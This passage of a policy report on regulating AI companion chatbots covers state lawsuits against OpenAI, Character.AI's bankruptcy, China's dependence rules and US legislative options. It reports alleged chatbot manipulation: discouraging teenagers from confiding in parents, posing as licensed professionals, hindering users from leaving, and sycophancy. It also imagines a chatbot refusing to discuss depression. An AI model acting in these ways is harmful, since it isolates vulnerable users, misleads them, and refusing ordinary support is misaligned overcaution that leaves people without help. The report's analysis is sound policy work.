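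Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to FOX 13 News Utah's *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

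Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it. The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The second allegation may be easier to prove because it doesn't require evidence that the chatbot made anyone ill.

OpenAI points to its protections for young users, including the version of ChatGPT for teenagers it introduced in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. If the states win, the judges will have to decide what to order for a product that has already changed.

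A victory would also bind only OpenAI. The company told Platformer that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That position obviously serves its interests, but a teenager who lost a ChatGPT account could indeed open one with a competitor the same evening.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and a coalition of 40 attorneys general quickly filed a notice in the case. The states had been investigating the company since a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide and had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that the company's chatbots had posed as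 licensed professionals and encouraged children to hide content from their parents.

Character.AI had restricted minors' access to some features voluntarily, so the attorneys general worried that a buyer could reverse those restrictions. They were also concerned that the company held users' private conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, which a buyer would acquire with the business. In November, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that a slightly larger group of attorneys general had objected to the sale of those conversations.

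In early December, a bidder won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced that the service will keep running and that user data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. That exception addresses part of the states' concern, but a company that adult users have never dealt with will hold the record of what they confided to a character.

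A bankruptcy court mainly deals with a failed company's assets and debts. It can attach conditions to a sale, but it doesn't decide whether a companion chatbot is safe. The attorneys general have reserved the right to challenge the sale, which may be the best chance any American authority has had to make a companion company's voluntary safeguards mandatory.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

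Of the countries discussed here, only China has detailed national rules on dependence that cover adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them in April 2026, and *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) confirms that they took effect on 15 July.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. A maker therefore can't avoid them by making no medical claims. A maker that offers health services must also follow the health authorities' rules, according to a full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt only if they don't involve ongoing emotional interaction,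 so it's not entirely clear whether the rules cover a general-purpose chatbot that a lonely person talks to every night.

Providers may not cater excessively to users in a way that causes dependence and damages their real relationships. They may not make addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Several practical duties follow:

- The service must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up if a user seems to be growing dependent.
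- When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold them back.
- If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives.
- The provider must assess safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and send the report to the provincial authorities.

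The rule on leaving is the most obviously useful one for other countries. An inspector can test it in a few minutes, and nobody has to diagnose dependence. The pop-up rule is harder to apply because the provider has to recognise dependence from conversations, which could also mean monitoring private distress much more closely.

China's maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has endangered someone's life. New York's attorney general could seek that much for two days of violations. But Chinese authorities can also shut the service down, which matters far more to a large company.

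The rules may already have reduced what people can use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's major AI platforms, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. The timing suggests they did so at least partly because of the rules.

Chinese scholars disagree about how well the rules fit the problem. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) compares an earlier draft with the California and New York laws. Xin argues that the American laws let adults decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the design. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) criticises the final rules for unclear definitions and for using too simple a criterion to identify vulnerable people. Dong and Wang want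 regulators to consider a user's mental condition. That would make sense for a rule about psychological harm, but it would require companies to find out which users are ill.

An American agency could not copy the whole text, because the article that prohibits dependence also prohibits content that violates "socialist core values", and a US court would strike down that content ban. The duties on breaks and on letting users leave would be much easier to defend.

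### Letting actual use trigger FDA review

The patient advocate Sneha Dave has urged regulating AI companions as medical devices. One way to do this would be to base the decision on how people use them. If enough people used a chatbot to cope with a mental disorder, the FDA could treat it as a device whatever its maker claimed. Makers would then have much less to gain from careful wording, and the FDA already has reviewers who know how to judge a depression trial.

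Congress would probably have to change the statute, because it defines a device by what the maker intends. Congress would also have to decide what "enough people" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a companion chatbot's 100,000 users want help with depression, while only 2% of a general-purpose chatbot's 100 million users do. A trigger based on the share of users would cover the companion, where 50,000 people want that help, but miss the general-purpose chatbot, where 2 million do. Using the number of users instead would cover the general-purpose chatbot, but would make the whole product a medical device, including uses such as recipes and homework help.

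The more serious objection is that people could lose support they can't replace. A company that had to run a trial before each major update might find it cheaper to make its chatbot refuse to discuss depression. If someone typed that they couldn't stop crying, the chatbot would then give them a helpline number and change the subject. This might be a small loss for a person with a therapist but a large one for someone who can't afford therapy or is afraid to tell anyone, and the people around them might not notice that the help had stopped.

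Research doesn't show how large this loss would be, because few people in the trial of giving up AI assistants had used them for emotional support. A milder rule would require incident reports and risk assessments from companies with widely used chatbots, but require trials only from companies that claim to treat illness. That would protect access better, but other chatbots could still be released without trials.

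### Widening the CPSC's statute

Congress could instead add software to the definition of a consumer product and diagnosed mental illness to the definition of an injury. Former CPSC commissioner Mary Boyle and Senators Klobuchar, Cantwell and Markey have pressed the agency to take on AI products, though they have not proposed this exact change. The main advantage of the change is that product safety law already applies whether or not a product makes medical claims. A company would have to report what it learned about serious harm, and the CPSC could seek a correction without reviewing every chatbot before sale.

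The CPSC would be poorly suited to this work. Its expertise is in fires, falls and choking, and its leadership doesn't want the responsibility. Congress would also have to define mental injury narrowly, since an agency that could recall any software that made people unhappy might recall video games and eventually news apps.

### New duties set by Congress or the FTC

Congress could also keep the old definitions and regulate chatbot companies directly. The bill that has attracted the most attention is Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves would face criminal penalties.

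The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. No vote by the full Senate is publicly known as of early December. The federal and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, and Covington says the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would let states add their own protections.

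The bill would still let minors use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Medill (2026), a student news service. That leaves a large gap, because far more people seek emotional support from ChatGPT than from products sold as companions. The ban also would not help an adult who had become dependent. Civil liberties groups, by contrast, object that the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

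Several other bills overlap with it:

- The KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the EU proposal of the same name, passed the House by 267 votes to 117 in June. It would require parental controls for chatbots, and "reasonable policies" against certain harms on online platforms. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that it would allow stricter state laws.
- The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Cruz and Schatz, would let parents set time limits and turn off notifications and rewards.
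- The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would create a federal framework for child safety and parental control. Curtis cites "unhealthy emotional dependence" as a reason for it, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported.

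A Senate committee has since advanced four child safety measures that conflict with the House package, which several senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Much of the argument is about whether platforms should owe children a "duty of care", which would require them to prevent harms such as depression and anxiety. Supporters say a weaker standard would protect companies in court. Carolyn Iodice of FIRE argues that the First Amendment "doesn’t let the government redesign the architecture" of places where people speak. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that companies would collect identity documents or scan faces to find out who is a minor.

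Senate negotiators have also drafted a broader bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the federal duty is vague about mental health, California and New York could lose specific safeguards and get little in return.

The FTC could use its existing powers to write rules that would cover adults as well. It could require evidence for claims about crisis safeguards, or prohibit chatbots from obstructing users who try to leave. But rulemaking would take years. Congress could move faster by specifying a few duties that don't depend on what a chatbot says, such as providing a working exit, reminding users to take breaks and reporting incidents, and by applying them to users of all ages.

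### A new agency

A new body could regulate every kind of chatbot, so that a company could not switch regulators by describing its chatbot differently. It could also hire psychiatrists and software engineers to work on the same cases. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a similar body for the largest technology platforms, a Digital Consumer Protection Commission, but Congress did not create it. In Australia, legal notices from a specialist regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, seem to have helped change companion services within months.

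If Congress created a new agency, it would still have to decide how much distress counts as harm, whether adults need protection from products they like, and which conversations the government may regulate. Passing the law, hiring staff and writing the first rules would probably take several years. The companies would know far more about their models than the agency did and would be eager to explain them, which is one way an industry comes to shape its own regulator.

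### Leaving it to courts and existing law

One argument against creating a new regulator is that trials have found only small average harms, and nobody knows how often chatbots cause serious illness. Courts can also examine individual injuries, using the transcripts, without restricting the millions of conversations that comfort people. The risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to improve their products even without a rule. State attorneys general and the FTC can pursue companies that lie about safety.

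Ambrose supports a version of this approach, though she would not leave everything to the courts. She recommends parental controls, industry standards, more research, and clear rules for licensed AI professional services and for children's conversations about suicide. She opposes bans for all minors, age checks for all users and legal time limits, and advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy". Her advice on sycophancy seems premature, because a trial has found that agreeable chatbots make real company slightly less satisfying, and companies can change how agreeable their models are. Her concern about cutting people off from useful tools is better founded.

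A court usually acts after somebody has been hurt. The families who sued Character.AI got settlements, but no judge decided whether its companion chatbots were safe. The company kept operating until it ran out of money, and anyone it injured who has not yet settled may now have to compete with its other creditors. People with milder injuries, such as months of dependence or lost sleep, will rarely find a lawyer willing to take the case.
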